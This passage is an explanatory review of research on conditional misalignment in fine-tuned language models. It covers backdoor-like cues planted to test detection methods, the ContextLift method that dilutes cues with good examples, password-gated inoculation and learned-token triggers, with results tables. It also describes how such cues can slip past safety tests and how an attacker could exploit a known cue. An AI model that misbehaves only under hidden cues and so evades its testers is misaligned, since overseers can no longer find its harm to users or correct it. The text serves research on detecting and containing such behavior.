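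Some cues are combinations of features. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes models with behaviors planted to test detection methods. One behavior appears only when a user asks about policy and also mentions a federal job. A tester with 1,000 possible features would have to check 499,500 pairs to find a cue like this. Another behavior appears when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. The models' training data also included prompts that resemble the cue but have ordinary answers. These examples make the behavior less likely to appear when a prompt only resembles the cue, so a test that comes close could still find nothing.

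### Moving the boundary

Examples of good behavior that contain the cue can break the link between the cue and bad behavior. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) describe conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. In a dataset of bad medical advice, every example pairs a bad answer with both a user's medical situation and a request for medical advice. The model can learn to rely on the situation alone, and then it misbehaves whenever a user mentions a medical matter, whatever the question is.

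The method copies the sentences before the first request in random training prompts and attaches them to unrelated requests that have good answers. In the earlier calculation, c now stands for the effect of the situation and r for the effect of the request. The bad examples require w + c + r = 1, and the ordinary good ones require w = 0. The new examples require w + c = 0, so c must be 0 and r must be 1, which means the bad behavior depends on the request.

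Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, and added good examples equal to 20% of the dataset. They tested the models on general questions, each preceded by one sentence about the user's situation that related to the training subject.

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary ones only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
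| Half with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Situations from everyday chat produced much of the reduction in bad behavior, which is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know the cue. However, the models still gave bad advice for 92.9% to 98.6% of direct requests in the training subject. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to preserve whatever narrow task the data taught, but it means the method limits where the bad behavior appears without removing it. The method also covers only cues that appear in the added examples. The test used one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of cue.

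A developer could instead choose the cue. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show an unwanted trait only when the inoculation prompt included a secret password, which a company could delete from users' messages. After training on bad financial advice, broad misalignment was 76.8% when the inoculation prompt included the correct password and at most 16.4% when the password was wrong, altered or missing. But the password did not fully confine the misalignment, which was still 11.0% with an ordinary prompt and no password.

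A behavior trained to depend on a specially learned token can also appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), mentioning a "quarantine mode" without the token raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like the training data and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Negating the training prompt often failed to prevent the behavior.

### Is a hidden behavior still an improvement?

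Dubiński and colleagues reply that these remedies remain useful, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on prompts with a cue. The drop that Jose and Stastny found when they used inoculation in reinforcement learning is a benefit of this kind. If a share f of prompts contains the cue, the overall rate of bad behavior is

f × (rate with the cue) + (1 − f) × (rate without it).

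GPT-4.1 trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time on the standard questions and 64.1% of the time when they had the classroom wrapper. With the course explanation in its training data, the rates were 0.2% and 8.0%, respectively. If 1% of prompts contained the wrapper, the explanation would lower the overall rate from 57.8% to 0.3%, and even if every prompt contained it, the rate would fall to 8.0%.

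The Hitler experiment is an exception, because inoculation raised the rate from zero to nearly 100% on one prompt. An average can also obscure which users are affected. Cues such as code templates would appear rarely in general chat but constantly in a programming tool, and an attacker who learned of a cue could include it in every prompt.

The benefit of confinement also depends on what the developer would have done without it. A model that gives misaligned answers to more than half of ordinary questions would fail almost any safety test, and the developer would probably fix it or not release it. A model that gives them to only 0.2% might pass and be released with its conditional failures undiscovered. Confinement can therefore improve a model's average behavior and still increase harm to users, unless the developer also tests near the boundary.
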